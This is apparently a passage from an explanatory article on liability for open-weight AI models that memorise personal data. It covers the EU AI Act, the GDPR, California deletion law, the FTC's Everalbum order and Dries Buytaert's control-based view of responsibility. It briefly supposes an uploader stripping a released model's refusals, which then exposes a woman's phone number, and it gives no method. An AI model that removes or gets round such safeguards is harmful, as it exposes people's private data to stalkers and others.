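
Different rules apply to finished AI systems. A company that adapts a general model for a high-risk purpose, such as selecting job applicants, can become the provider of that system no matter how little computing power it uses. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

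The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. An uploader whose modification is too small to trigger the AI Act's duties for providers can still be a controller of the personal data in the model. The GDPR matters more for the woman in Lyon, because the AI Act gives her no right to have her number erased.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. The closest equivalent is a California law that lets residents ask larger businesses to delete personal information collected from them. A 2024 amendment clarified that such information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. But the law excludes much publicly available information, so it may not cover a phone number that a developer found on an open web page.

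The FTC can sometimes make a company delete a model. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures, after alleging that the company had misled users. Such an order would not apply to copies that outsiders had already downloaded. All 50 states require companies to notify people of certain data breaches, but these laws usually cover only the kinds of information they list, such as a name together with a Social Security number.

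### Who should be liable

In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues that everyone should answer for the decisions they control. He would make developers responsible for testing and release, sites like Hugging Face for showing where files came from and whether they are intact, companies for what their products can access, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with Drupal, whose makers are not responsible for a website that a fraudster builds with it but are responsible for how they handle reports of security flaws.

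In the phone number case, this principle would not excuse the developer just because someone else removed the refusals. The developer chose the training data and released a model that had memorised the number. The uploader made the number easier to obtain, and a stalker who looks it up is responsible for doing so. But the woman may be unable to find either the uploader or the stalker, so even a fair division of responsibility could leave her without compensation for most of the harm.

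The opposing view is that the decision to release a model matters most. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them or keep the safeguards in place, so one organisation can protect everyone only before release. Developers also know what may follow, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released gpt-oss. Unlike an anonymous uploader, a developer usually has a known address and can insure itself against claims.

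Buytaert accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release. One of his comparisons also supports holding developers liable for what others do. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer later injures someone. The bar could have foreseen the danger and refused to serve the customer, even though it did not directly cause the injury.

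Developers can reply that, unlike the bartender, who sees the customer, they can't foresee every modification. If they had to pay for all later misuse, universities and small companies might stop publishing weights, leaving users dependent on a few hosts that receive their private data. Buytaert argues that governments should block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would reduce the danger. He excludes ordinary fraud and abuse from "catastrophic", so a leaked phone number would not justify blocking a release. But a developer can be free to publish a model and still be liable for the harm it causes. A court could hold the developer responsible for exposing data that reasonable testing before release, including hostile fine-tuning, would have found, but not for data that someone else added later.

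The GDPR already allows people to claim compensation for financial loss and distress. When several controllers are responsible for harm from the same processing, each can be liable to the victim for the full amount and then recover a share from the others. This would help the woman if the uploader had disappeared, but the developer could argue that the uploader's processing was separate from its own. The EDPB takes a similar approach to datasets in its draft on web scraping, which says that an organisation that collects data is not, in principle, responsible for another organisation's reuse of it.

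New EU product liability rules, which cover software, including AI, apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. But the rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and victims cannot claim compensation under them for a privacy violation alone. The woman would therefore have to rely mainly on the GDPR. To win, she would have to show that a controller broke the law and that this caused her harm, which is difficult if she cannot tell which copy of the model gave out her number.
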